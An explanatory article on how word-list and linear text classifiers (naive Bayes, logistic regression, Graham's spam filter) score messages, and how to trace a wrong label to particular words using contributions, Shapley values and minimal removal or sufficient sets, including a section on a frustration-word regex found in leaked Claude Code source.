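# Tracing a text classifier's mistakes to particular words

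## What a word-list classifier is

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of writing one label from a fixed set. Mail filters, for example, separate spam from ordinary mail. Other classifiers sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable, news stories by subject, or web pages by language. The task is old by the standards of computing. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026), traces naive Bayes, a method still in use, to a 1961 paper on assigning subjects to documents.

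A word-list classifier labels a text according to which listed words appear in it or how often they appear. People can choose the list, or a program can learn it from examples. Grammar, tone and word order have almost no effect unless the list includes whole phrases. The method is crude, but the entire classifier fits in a table of words and numbers, so anyone with the table can redo a decision by hand.

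A classifier that assigns a single label, such as spam, can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a message wrongly given the label, such as a dentist's reminder marked as spam. A false negative is a message that should have received the label but didn't. Human judgment determines which messages should have the label. When people disagree, as they often do about whether a message sounds angry, it isn't clear that there is an error to trace.

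The share of messages a classifier labels correctly is a poor guide to either kind of error. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a company that wants to find the 100 posts about its pies among a million. A classifier that never applies the label gets 99.99% of the posts right but misses all 100 about the pies.

### From a message to a set of counts

Before any list can apply, a program has to cut the message into tokens. A token is the unit that the classifier counts: usually a word, sometimes a word with its capitals, punctuation or position. O'Connor (2025), in *Text Classification*, a set of course slides, uses the sentence "i hate the actor i love the movie". After cutting and counting, this is what remains of it:

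| i | the | hate | love | actor | movie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A table of word counts is usually called a bag of words. It records how many times each word appears but not the order of the words. "I love the actor I hate the movie" and "I hate the actor I love the movie" produce the same table, so a classifier that works from these counts must give both sentences the same label, whatever its list contains.

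Small choices at this stage determine what a list can match. *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (Zschache and Hartwig, 2025) uses default software settings for some of its models. These settings lowercase the text, strip punctuation and drop single-character tokens, which would delete both i's from O'Connor's sentence. Other programs reduce every word count to 1, because for some tasks whether a word occurs matters more than how often. Jurafsky and Martin also describe a simple way to handle negation. The program adds the prefix NOT_ to each word between a "not" or "n't" and the next punctuation mark, so "didn't like this movie" yields the tokens NOT_like, NOT_this and NOT_movie. A list can then treat "like" and NOT_like as separate words.

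### Lists that people write

In the simplest kind of word-list classifier, a single match triggers the label, regardless of the other words in the text. A forum might, for example, hold back every post that contains any of fifty slurs.

Entries can be longer than one word. SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter, has a rule for the phrase "one hundred percent guaranteed" and another for any mention of millions of dollars. It combines these with rules about things other than wording, such as the route an email took.

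A somewhat more complex program counts its matches. A well-known example is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), which psychologists use to measure emotion and other themes in writing. *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2007* (Pennebaker, Chung and colleagues) describes a dictionary of almost 4,500 words and word stems. The program looks up each word in a text and adds one to the count for every category that contains it. "Cried" raises five counts: sadness, negative emotion, overall affect, verbs and past-tense verbs. The stem hungr* catches "hungry", "hungrier" and "hungriest". People filled most of the psychological categories by hand. The developers gathered candidate words from rating scales, a thesaurus and dictionaries, and a word stayed in its category if two of three judges agreed that it belonged there.

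LIWC's output is mostly a set of percentages. It becomes a classifier once someone adds a rule, such as counting a review as favourable if its positive words outnumber its negative ones. An early test compared LIWC's word counts with four judges' ratings of essays by 72 students, covering emotion and other qualities. Pennebaker and colleagues call the agreement high, but the correlations they print are 0.41 for positive emotion, 0.31 for negative emotion, 0.22 for anger and 0.07 for sadness, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. One reason may be that the positive-emotion words O'Connor reprints include "free", "like" and "well", which don't always express emotion.

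Some lists grade their words by strength. The MPQA Subjectivity Lexicon marks 6,885 words as strongly or weakly positive or negative, so a program could give two points for a strong word and one for a weak one.

### Weights that a program learns

Once words carry different numbers of points, a program can set the points itself. The result is a linear model, which computes a score for each message:

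$$\text{score} = b + w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_n c_n$$

Here $c_1$ is the number of times the first word on the list occurs in the message, and $w_1$ is that word's weight, which is the same for every message. The constant $b$ is the base term (also called the intercept or bias), which is the score before any words are counted. The message receives the label if its score is above the threshold. A word's contribution to the message's score is its weight times its count, so a word with a positive weight moves the score towards the label and one with a negative weight moves it away. Adding one to the base term has the same effect as lowering the threshold by one, so many programs fix the threshold at zero and adjust only the base term.

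Hand-written lists fit the same formula. *Logistic Regression for Text Classification* (O'Connor, 2024) presents a keyword count as a linear model with a weight for each word. Listed words have a weight of 1 and all other words have a weight of 0, so the score is the number of matches. If the threshold is zero, a single match triggers the label.

A learned classifier typically has a weight for every word in its training data, a set of messages that people have already labelled. Naive Bayes bases each word's weight on how much more common the word is in messages with the label than in messages without it. Logistic regression starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them all step by step until the probabilities it computes fit the training labels as closely as possible. A linear support vector machine has weights chosen to make the gap between the two groups of training messages as wide as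 possible, with a penalty for each message that falls inside the gap or on the wrong side.

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate naive Bayes with five miniature film reviews, three unfavourable and two favourable. "Predictable" occurs once among the 14 words of the unfavourable reviews and never among the 9 words of the favourable ones. The method adds one to the count of each of the 20 distinct words in both groups, so that no word has a probability of zero. "Predictable" then has a frequency of 2/34 in the unfavourable group and 1/29 in the favourable one. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these frequencies, about 0.53, is the word's weight towards "unfavourable". The base term is the natural logarithm of the ratio of unfavourable to favourable reviews, three to two, which is about 0.41. The word "with" occurs in none of the five reviews, so it has no weight and the program skips it in later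 messages.

Naive Bayes computes each weight separately. The other two methods set all the weights together, so a word's weight can depend on which other words tend to appear with it in the training messages.

A classifier can learn a separate weight for every word, or it can use a ready-made list to compute two totals, one for positive words and one for negative. Jurafsky and Martin expect separate weights to work better when there are plenty of training messages that resemble the ones to come. With few or unrepresentative messages, the two totals may carry over better to new text.

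### The frustration list in Claude Code

Word lists remain in use even where far stronger tools are available. Anthropic develops Claude, a family of large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. On 31 March 2026, the company accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its assistant for programmers. The public package contained a .map file with the program's full, readable code, according to *The Claude Code Source Leak* (Kim, 2026).

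Claude Code had a file, userPromptKeywords.ts, that listed words and phrases treated as signs of a frustrated user. According to PCWorld's *Claude Code is scanning your messages for curse words* (2026), the program checked every message a user submitted against this list. The list was a regular expression, or regex, a decades-old notation for text patterns that does little more than an ordinary search box. It matched "wtf", "omfg", "horrible", "awful", "screw this" and "this sucks", among others, and any one match was enough to flag the message as frustrated. The full pattern, which readers posted under Slashdot's *Claude Code Leak Reveals a 'Stealth' Mode for GenAI Code Contributions* (2026), has 17 alternatives, several of them with variants. It includes "damn it" but not "dammit", and it matches "horrible" by itself but "terrible" only directly after an expletive.

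The developer Rahat Chowdhury, whom Tangermann quotes in *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language*, found that when the program detected a match, it logged the entry "is_negative: true" and behaved no differently towards the user. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, replied that the list was one of the signals the team used to find out whether people were having a good experience, and that the team put the results on a dashboard. The leak did not include Claude's web and desktop apps, so it did not show whether they had a similar list.

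Many programmers, including Kim, found it funny that a company with some of the best language models in the world would measure mood with a word search. But Kim also explained in Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* that a regex costs practically nothing to run, while an LLM call for every message would be expensive at Claude Code's scale. He described the list as a "product health metric" that shows whether frustration rises or falls from one release to the next.

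How accurate the list has to be depends on that purpose. One Slashdot reader pointed out that the list would mark "wtf! It is working!" as negative, which is a false positive. Another complained that it missed frustration expressed politely or in languages other than English, which would be false negatives. These errors may not do much harm to a trend line. If the list misses the same share of annoyed users in every release, a rise in matches still points to a rise in annoyance. That no longer holds if the users change, for example because a new release attracts many people who write in Japanese. The same errors would be much more serious in a decision about one user.

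*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) puts the cost of labelling a million texts on one dataset at $463 to $2,702 for prompting an LLM and $7 to $11 for small neural classifiers. Matching texts against a short word list takes less computation than either.

A classifier with learned word weights can also match an LLM's accuracy on some tasks. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (Sada, Mishin and colleagues, 2026) compares a variant of naive Bayes trained on labelled texts with LLMs given only instructions and at most five examples. On news stories in four subject areas, naive Bayes was right 89.1% of the time and an LLM with 27 billion parameters 89.0%. Naive Bayes took 0.03 milliseconds per story and the LLM more than 13 seconds. On Amazon reviews, naive Bayes was much less accurate, at 88.2% against 98.0%. The comparison somewhat favours naive Bayes, because it had about 10,000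 labelled texts to learn from in each task; a smaller LLM that also trained on labelled news stories reached 93.3%. This variant of naive Bayes also uses pairs of words as tokens, which preserves a little of the word order.

Zschache and Hartwig got a comparable result with 378 public submissions about where Germany should store its nuclear waste. Their most energy-efficient model, a linear one that counts sequences of two or three characters rather than words, was more accurate than several LLMs that had no training on the task.

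The two methods can be combined. Sada and colleagues also had naive Bayes label every text and passed only the uncertain cases to the LLM. On the Amazon reviews, passing on 43% of the texts was enough to bring accuracy to 97.2%. When the word weights produce a confident mistake, a setup like this never passes the text to the stronger LLM.

Some mistakes are easy to trace. In "wtf! It is working!", the pattern matches only "wtf". But a learned classifier that sends an ordinary email to the spam folder may have added up several hundred weights, some towards the label and some away from it, and a single word may not stand out. Even in the easy case, identifying the word doesn't settle whether the fault lies with the word, the person who put it on the list, or a method that cannot take account of the three words after it. Given one wrongly labelled message, which words caused the mistake, and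 how much does knowing them explain?

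## How much each word adds to the score

When a classifier adds up word weights, anyone who repeats the addition can see how much each word had to do with a wrong label. Suppose that a spam filter has a base term of −1.5 and a threshold of 0. A dentist's office sends a patient a message that contains five words from the filter's list, once each:

| Term | Weight | Count | Contribution | Running total |
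|---|---|---|---|---|
| base term | | | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| free | +1.6 | 1 | +1.6 | 0.1 |
| click | +1.2 | 1 | +1.2 | 1.3 |
| invoice | +0.7 | 1 | +0.7 | 2.0 |
| appointment | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| confirmed | −0.3 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.8 |

The score of 0.8 is above the threshold, so a legitimate message goes to the spam folder. The calculation follows the formula for a linear model. With a value $x_i$ for each word in place of its count, the formula is

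$$\text{score} = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

In the dentist's message, each value is simply the count. Some classifiers scale the counts first.

The table accounts for the whole score. The filter only added these six numbers, and words that aren't on its list added zero. No part of the score comes from tone, word order or combinations of words, and each word contributes the same amount whatever order the words are added in.

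A word's contribution, unlike its weight, varies from message to message. If the dentist had written "free" twice, it would have contributed 3.2. The word with the largest weight on the list contributes nothing to a message that doesn't contain it. In *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words*, Horn, Arras and colleagues (2017) multiplied each weight by the word's value in each document rather than ranking words by weight, because a classifier can give a very large weight to a word that hardly ever occurs. They point out that highlighting the words that contributed most to a single decision can reveal why the classifier got a document wrong.

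### The unit of the score

In logistic regression, the score is a log-odds. The odds of spam are the probability that a message is spam divided by the probability that it isn't, and the log-odds is the natural logarithm of that ratio. The logistic function turns it back into a probability:

$$P(\text{spam}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{score}}}$$

A score of 0.8 gives the dentist's message odds of about 2.2 to 1, or a 69% probability of being spam. The threshold of 0 corresponds to 50%.

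Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so each word multiplies the odds by a fixed factor wherever it occurs. "Free" multiplies them by about 5 and "appointment" by about 0.4. The change in probability, however, depends on the rest of the message. "Free" raises the probability for the dentist's message from 31% to 69%, but in a message that already scored 5 without it, it would raise the probability only from 99.3% to 99.9%. It is therefore safer to report contributions in log-odds than in percentage points.

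Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper made public decades later, added up evidence in the same way but with a different logarithm. His unit is the deciban, and each deciban multiplies the odds by $10^{1/10}$, or about 1.26. One of his examples asks whether a man died of heart failure. In Turing's illustrative statistics, two thirds of people who die of heart failure die in bed, compared with a quarter of people who die of other causes. The ratio is 8/3, so a death in bed adds 4.3 decibans. A father who died of heart failure adds 3.8, and a bedroom on the ground floor adds 10. The prior odds of 1 to 4, which serve as a base term, subtract 6. The total is 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1. On this scale, "free" in the dentist's message is worth about 7 decibans.

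The sum can include terms for things other than single words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, score a film review with six features and made-up weights. Three favourable words add 7.5 and two unfavourable ones take away 10. The word "no" takes away 1.2, three pronouns add 1.5, and an exclamation mark would add 2 if there were one. The last feature is the logarithm of the review's length, which adds 2.93. With a base term of 0.1, the score is 0.83, which gives a 70% probability that the review is favourable. Without the length term, the score would be negative and the review would be labelled unfavourable, so an explanation that listed only the words would be incomplete.

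A linear support vector machine computes the same kind of sum, so its word contributions account for the score just as fully. But the score is a distance from the decision boundary, not a log-odds, so the logistic function can't convert it to a meaningful probability without further adjustment.

### The same sum in naive Bayes

Naive Bayes starts from probabilities and arrives at the same formula. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a message is spam is the share of all mail that is spam, times the probability of the message's words in a spam message, divided by their probability in any message. The probability that the message is good has the same divisor, which cancels out when we divide the first probability by the second to get the odds of spam.

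The "naive" step is to treat the words as independent of each other within each kind of mail, so that the probability of all the words together is the product of their separate probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid m)}{P(\text{good}\mid m)} = \ln\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{good})} + \sum_i c_i \ln\frac{P(w_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(w_i\mid \text{good})}$$

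The first term on the right is the base term. Each word's weight is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the word is in spam than in good mail. Programs also use logarithms because, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the product of many small probabilities can become too small for a computer to represent.

The classifier trained on the miniature film reviews labels the new review "predictable with no fun" as unfavourable. The score starts with the base term of 0.41, and "predictable" adds 0.53. "No" has the same counts as "predictable", so it also adds 0.53. "Fun" occurred once in the favourable reviews and never in the unfavourable ones, so it subtracts 0.85, and "with" has no weight. The total is 0.62, which means odds of 1.86 to 1, or a 65% probability, that the review is unfavourable. Multiplying the original probabilities gives the same odds.

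The sum shows exactly what the classifier computed, even though naive Bayes wrongly assumes that the words in a message are independent. "Click" and "here" often occur together, but naive Bayes counts them as two separate pieces of evidence.

### Paul Graham's spam filter

The programmer Paul Graham described a well-known filter of this kind in *A Plan for Spam* (2002). He had spent about six months writing rules for individual features of spam before he tried statistics. He reported that on his own mail, the statistical filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and produced no false positives.

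The filter learned from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones. It split each message into tokens, including the headers and any HTML code, and counted how often each token occurred in the two collections. If $b$ is the number of occurrences in spam, $g$ the number in good mail, and $n_b$ and $n_g$ are the numbers of messages in the two collections, the token's spam probability is

$$p = \frac{b/n_b}{b/n_b + 2g/n_g}$$

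The program caps each of the two rates at 1 and keeps $p$ between .01 and .99. It computes no probability for a token if $b + 2g$ is less than 5. When such a token appears in a new message, the program assigns it .4, because Graham found that unfamiliar words are usually fairly innocent.

The 2 in the formula doubles the counts from good mail. Graham considered losing a legitimate message an order of magnitude worse than letting a spam message through, and he found by trial and error that doubling worked well to avoid such losses. A token equally common in both collections gets a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/2. The doubling lowers each token's log-odds by ln 2, or about 0.69, unless the token hits one of the limits.

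For a new message, the filter picks the 15 tokens whose probabilities are furthest from .5 and combines them:

$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15}}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15} + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{15})}$$

The odds that correspond to $P$ are the product of the separate odds $p_i/(1-p_i)$, so the log-odds of $P$ are the sum of the separate log-odds. Graham's *Probability*, a short note on the formula, gives a simpler example. Suppose that a person taller than 7 feet has a 60% chance of playing basketball, and a person with a ball under one arm has a 72% chance. For someone who fits both descriptions, the formula gives 79.4%. The separate log-odds are 0.41 and 0.94, which sum to 1.35, and the logistic function converts 1.35 to 79.4%.

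In Graham's own mail, "sex" had a spam probability of .97 and "sexy" .99. He gives a message with both words and no other evidence a 99.97% probability of being spam. In log-odds, .97 becomes 3.48 and .99 becomes 4.60. Their sum is 8.07, which converts back to 99.97%. His spam threshold of .9 becomes 2.20. He limits each token's probability to between .01 and .99, so no token can add or subtract more than 4.60.

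The base term in this formula is zero. In a message to a Python mailing list the same month, the Python developer Tim Peters (2002) derived the formula from Bayes' rule and found that it agrees with naive Bayes only if spam and good mail are equally common. He suggested that Graham might have needed the doubling because Graham received twice as much good mail as spam. If so, the correction was much larger than necessary, because the doubling can subtract 0.69 from the score for each of the 15 tokens, while a base term for that ratio would subtract it only once.

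Graham printed the 15 tokens and their probabilities for what he called an atypical spam message. Converted to log-odds, they are:

| Towards spam | | Away from spam | |
|---|---|---|---|
| madam | +4.60 | shortest | −3.00 |
| promotion | +4.60 | mandatory | −3.00 |
| republic | +4.60 | standardization | −2.53 |
| enter | +2.28 | sorry | −2.41 |
| quality | +2.11 | supported | −2.31 |
| investment | +1.79 | people's | −2.31 |
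| valuable | +1.54 | organization | −1.95 |
| | | very | −1.75 |

The left side sums to 21.51 and the right side to −19.28. The score is therefore 2.23, a probability of .9027, which is slightly above the threshold of 2.20. Graham called "enter" a "genuine miss" because it got its high probability from unsubscribe instructions but had an innocent meaning here. So a correct label can depend on a word whose probability came from a different use.

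Graham also printed a false negative, a spam message that got through. Its tokens included "perl", "python", "tcl", "scripting" and "morris", all at the lower limit of .01 because he wrote about programming and had a friend called Morris. These five contributed −23.0, while "guarantee", "cgi" and "prices" contributed +10.0. The total was −35.3. Graham thought the message would probably have been caught by the filter of someone without his interests and friends. That is plausible, but the other ten tokens still contributed −12.3, including −7.8 from "graham" and "paul". Another person's filter would have different weights for most of these words, and other tokens might take some of the 15 places.

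Graham objected to filters such as SpamAssassin that add up points, because nobody knows what a point means. A log-odds has a meaning, but the probability it implies can be far from the truth. Another of Graham's spam messages had 15 tokens with a spam probability of .99 each. Their log-odds sum to 68.9, which implies odds of about $10^{30}$ to 1. No collection of 8,000 messages can justify that much confidence. The odds are so high because the calculation treats 15 tokens that tend to occur together as independent evidence.

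### A printed explanation

Software can print a breakdown like this for any linear classifier. ELI5's *Debugging scikit-learn text classification pipeline*, a tutorial for one such program, trains logistic regression on posts from four internet newsgroups and then asks which group a new post belongs to. The post is about kidney stones and comes from sci.med, the medical group. The classifier has about 35,800 weights for each group and computes four separate scores:

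| Group | Base term | Sum over words | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alt.atheism | −10.453 | +1.743 | −8.709 | .000 |
| comp.graphics | −1.379 | −3.213 | −4.592 | .010 |
| sci.med | −5.013 | +8.958 | 3.945 | .989 |
| soc.religion.christian | −0.258 | −6.899 | −7.157 | .001 |

Each score is the sum of the values in the two columns before it, apart from rounding. To get the printed probabilities, the program applies the logistic function to each score and then rescales the four results so that they sum to 1. The logistic function turns 3.945 into .981, and rescaling raises that to .989.

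The base terms are surprisingly large. The one for alt.atheism is about −10.5. In naive Bayes, the base term reflects how common a label is, and since about 21% of the tutorial's test posts come from alt.atheism, that would suggest a value of about −1.3. Logistic regression instead sets the base term together with all the weights. The base term is the score of a post with no words, and since no real post is like that, it can be extreme as long as the words in ordinary posts make up for it. After the tutorial removed headers and footers from the posts and retrained the classifier, the base term for sci.med went from −5.013 to −1.716. Common words like "do" and "my" now had high weights, and the tutorial suggests that the classifier may have been using them as a substitute for a base term.

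A base term doesn't belong to any particular word, so one can either leave it as a separate row or divide it among words. Horn and colleagues add an equal share of it to every word in the vocabulary, including words the document doesn't contain. With ELI5's vocabulary, each word would get about −0.0003 of the −10.453 for alt.atheism, so nearly all of it would go to absent words. The total would still be exact, but the explanation would be harder to read.

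With more than two labels, the highest score wins, even if it is negative. A later version of the tutorial's classifier, which uses short sequences of characters instead of words, gives the same post a score of −0.656 for sci.med, but the post still gets the right label because the other three scores are below −5. Tracing an error therefore means comparing the wrong label's score with the right label's. "Graphics" has a weight of −2.171 for sci.med and +1.702 for comp.graphics. If a medical post about X-ray images ended up in the graphics group, each "graphics" in it would have raised the comp.graphics score by 3.87 relative to the sci.med score, more than either weight alone.

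### The choice of baseline

Saying that "free" added 1.6 to the score means comparing the message with one that doesn't contain "free". Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that weight times value is exactly a feature's contribution in a linear model, but with an unstated baseline of zero. Their example is a model that uses a person's height, weight and gender. Being male contributes nothing to a man's score if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1, even though both versions of the model give him the same score.

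Word counts are less arbitrary, because a count of zero means that the word is absent. Still, one may want to know why a message scored higher than usual, and the natural comparison is then an average message. A word's contribution becomes its weight times the difference between its value here and its average value:

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

Suppose that "free" occurs 0.5 times in the average message, "click" 0.25 times, and "invoice", "appointment" and "confirmed" 0.1 times each. Suppose also that the list contains "unsubscribe", with a weight of +2.0 and an average count of 0.2. The dentist's message now has two equally exact explanations:

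| Term | Compared with absence | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| constant | −1.50 | −0.05 |
| free | +1.60 | +0.80 |
| click | +1.20 | +0.90 |
| invoice | +0.70 | +0.63 |
| appointment | −0.90 | −0.81 |
| confirmed | −0.30 | −0.27 |
| unsubscribe (absent) | 0 | −0.40 |
| **score** | **0.80** | **0.80** |

"Free" contributes most in one column. "Click" contributes most in the other, because "free" is common and its presence is less remarkable. Words that aren't in the message also contribute there. SHAP's *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression*, another software tutorial, notes the same effect in film reviews, where the absence of "bad" often matters as much as the words that are present.

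The comparison with the average gives the same numbers as Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's profit among its members. A member's Shapley value is the average rise in profit when that member joins, taken over every possible group of the others. For a classifier, the words are the members and the score is the profit. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves that in a linear model with independent features, a word changes the expected score by $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$ whichever other words have already joined, so its Shapley value is that same amount. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) gives the same formula and credits it to earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. It prints the base term $b$ as the constant, but the contributions add up to the score only if the constant is the score of the average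 message, which is −0.05 in the example. In models where words interact, the change a word makes differs from group to group, and the average hides those differences.

Words in real messages are not independent, so it matters whether a missing word's value is filled in from messages in general or from messages that resemble this one in the words already known. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares the two methods for linear models. The formula above still holds for the first method when words are correlated. The second can give credit to a word that the classifier doesn't use, as Chen and colleagues also note. If "here" had a weight of zero but usually occurred next to "click", it could receive part of the credit for "click". That may be informative about the mail, but a word with a weight of zero can't have produced the classifier's mistake.

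Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of baseline strongly affects the result and that a neutral baseline may not exist. When a filter has wrongly flagged a message, a word's absence is usually a more useful baseline than an average, because the sender can leave out a word such as "free".

### Values that depend on the other words

So far, the value of a word has depended only on that word. Many classifiers scale the counts so that length alone doesn't give a message an extreme score. A common method, tf-idf, multiplies each count by a factor that is larger for rarer words. It then usually divides all the results by the square root of the sum of their squares.

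scikit-learn's *Feature extraction*, part of the documentation of a widely used Python library, works through six tiny documents. One word occurs three times in four of them, but its value is 0.819, 1.0, 0.473 and 0.581, depending on what else the document contains. In documents that contain no other word, its value is 1.0 whether it occurs two, three or four times.

The score is still an exact sum of weight times value, but a word's contribution no longer equals the change in score from deleting it. Suppose the dentist's five words are equally rare. Each then has a value of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.447, and "free" contributes 0.716. Deleting it raises the value of the other four to 0.5. Their contributions have a positive sum, which grows as the values rise, so the score falls by only 0.679. A word with a weight of zero can also affect the score. Adding 15 such words, just as rare, would halve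 every value, although each contributes exactly zero.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) calculated how this affects LIME, a popular attribution method, in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. LIME deletes random sets of words from a text, runs the classifier on thousands of the shortened copies and fits a simple linear model to the results. For a linear classifier with tf-idf values, LIME gives each word a score of about 1.36 times its weight times its value. The factor is above 1 because the copies lose about half of their distinct words on average, which raises the values of the words that remain. The derivation relies on several approximations, but it closely matched 100 runs of LIME on a text with 29 distinct words. Since the factor is about the same for every word, LIME ranks the words correctly but overstates how much each one adds to the classifier's score.

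In Graham's filter, a token's effect depends on the other tokens in a different way, because only the 15 tokens farthest from .5 count. In the message with "madam" and "republic", the weakest of the 15 was "valuable", at +1.54. Another token with a spam probability of .9, or +2.20 in log-odds, would have replaced "valuable" and raised the score by only 0.66. A token at .1 would have replaced it and lowered the score by 3.74. The token at .1 would therefore have changed the score more than five times as much as the token at .9, although the two are equally strong evidence in opposite directions.

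Ties make this worse. In the spam message with 15 tokens at .99, further tokens at .99 contributed nothing, because the filter took the first 15 it came across. Word order therefore had some influence, although a bag of words is supposed to ignore it. The developers of SpamBayes, a filter that started from Graham's method, called a related problem "cancellation disease". One of them recalls it in *spamprob combining*, a message from their mailing list. Up to hundreds of tokens at .01 competed with hundreds at .99, and the result was useless. This was often a factor in the filter's worst errors.

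SpamBayes dropped the fixed limits of .01 and .99 from Graham's method. Linux Journal's *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* describes combining the tokens with a chi-square test, which produces a pair of probabilities for each message instead of a single sum. SpamAssassin's documentation cites both Graham's article and this chi-square method as sources for its Bayesian component. In a filter that combines words this way, each word still has its own spam probability but no longer adds a fixed amount to the final score.

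## Which words made the difference

The dentist's message scored 0.8, but a score of 0.1 would also have been over the threshold for spam, and the patient would still have missed the message. The word contributions account for the whole score, but finding which words made the difference between the inbox and the spam folder takes a little more arithmetic.

Someone who asks which words are to blame may want to know which words contributed most, which words the label would not have survived without, or which words would have been enough to produce it. The contributions directly show only which words contributed most: "free" with 1.6, followed by "click" with 1.2. To see what the label depended on, we can delete words and add up the rest again. The last column of this table repeats the exercise for a stricter filter, which has the same word weights but a base term of −0.5:

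| Words removed | Score with base term −1.5 | Score with base term −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8 (spam) | 1.8 (spam) |
| free | −0.8 (good) | 0.2 (spam) |
| click | −0.4 (good) | 0.6 (spam) |
| invoice | 0.1 (spam) | 1.1 (spam) |
| free, click | −2.0 (good) | −1.0 (good) |
| free, invoice | −1.5 (good) | −0.5 (good) |
| click, invoice | −1.1 (good) | −0.1 (good) |

"Appointment" and "confirmed" have negative weights, so removing them only raises the score.

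With the original base term, removing either "free" or "click" reverses the label. "Invoice" also moved the score towards spam, but without it the message would still have scored 0.1 and gone to the spam folder.

A minimal removal set is a set of words that changes the label when removed and contains no unnecessary words. The original message has two such sets, {free} and {click}. The set {free, click} isn't minimal, because removing either word alone is enough. The message would therefore have reached the inbox if either word had been missing. In this sense, "free" is no more responsible for the label than "click", even though its contribution is larger.

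### Shared blame

The stricter filter gives the message a score of 1.8. Removing a single word never reverses the label, but removing any two of "free", "click" and "invoice" does, so the message has three minimal removal sets of two words each. Someone who tested the words one at a time might wrongly conclude that none of them was responsible.

The word "invoice" still contributes 0.7, but its effect on the label has changed. With the original filter, it made no difference. With the stricter one, it matters exactly as much as "free", because any two of the three words are enough to keep the message in the spam folder, regardless of which words contribute more.

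Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, found this pattern in credit decisions. They trained a logistic regression on data about 71,938 loans and simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose estimated probability of default is above 23%. They replaced facts about an applicant with average values instead of deleting them. For one rejected applicant, they considered only the size of the loan and the applicant's income. Setting either to the average would have reversed the decision. After they lowered the lender's limit by 2.5 percentage points, reversing the decision required changing both.

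They also calculated Shapley values for the decision itself rather than the score. Loan size and income received 0.5 each under both limits. The applicant can tell from the minimal sets, but not from these values, whether changing one of the two is enough or both have to change. Two rejected applicants had the same most important features but very different options. One had six minimal sets and the other had fifteen, and the only set they shared was the size of the loan.

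A complete answer to "which words made the difference?" is a list of sets, and the list can be very long. Suppose a message scores 4.9 and contains twenty words that contribute 0.5 each. Removing nine of them leaves the score at 0.4, and removing a tenth brings it to −0.1. Any ten of the twenty words therefore form a minimal removal set, so the list contains 184,756 equally good sets.

### Words that would have been enough

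Whether a word is enough to send a message to the spam folder depends on what we assume about the other words. With the original filter, a message that contained only "free" would score 0.1 and go to spam, but a message with "free", "appointment" and "confirmed" would score −1.1 and reach the inbox.

A stricter definition avoids the ambiguity by calling a set of words sufficient if the label stays the same whichever of the message's other words we delete. The hardest test is to keep the two words with negative weights and delete everything else outside the set. With the original filter, "free" and "click" together pass this test with a score of 0.1, but neither passes alone. With the stricter filter, any two of "free", "click" and "invoice" pass.

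Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, set out a general rule that dates from 2020: every minimal sufficient set shares at least one member with every minimal removal set. If a sufficient set had no word in common with some removal set, deleting the removal set would leave the sufficient set intact, and the label would have to both change and stay the same, which is impossible. The original message has the removal sets {free} and {click}, so its sufficient set must contain both words. Anyone with a complete list of one kind of set can use the rule to work out the complete list of the other.

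Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, showed how to find a smallest sufficient set for any linear classifier. In one of their examples, a naive Bayes classifier guesses from four radio stations whether a listener is young. This listener likes stations 1 and 3 and dislikes 2 and 4, and the score is 2.56 in favour of "young". For each station, one calculates how far the score could fall if the listener's opinion were different:

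| Station | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.43 |
| 2 | 5.90 |
| 3 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 2.49 |

The method fixes opinions one at a time, starting with the one whose change could lower the score most, until the rest can no longer change the result. Fixing stations 1 and 2 is enough here. Even if the opinions of both other stations were different, the score would fall by at most 2.49, to 0.07.

Marques-Silva and colleagues also listed the minimal sufficient sets of features for 94,174 cases from 37 data sets. Even though they stopped at a million sets per case, the average was about 29,200, though some cases had just one. Their program took an average of 0.23 seconds per case, so the difficulty is in reading the results. They suggest counting how often each feature occurs across the sets.

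Their definition is also stricter than the one for the dentist's message, because the features outside the set can take any value. In a mail filter, this would allow words to be added as well as deleted. Adding enough words like "appointment" would bring almost any message below the threshold, so a sufficient set would have to include facts such as "the word 'meeting' does not occur". Nobody would blame a spam label on an absent word, which is a good reason to consider only deletions.

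### Finding a smallest removal set

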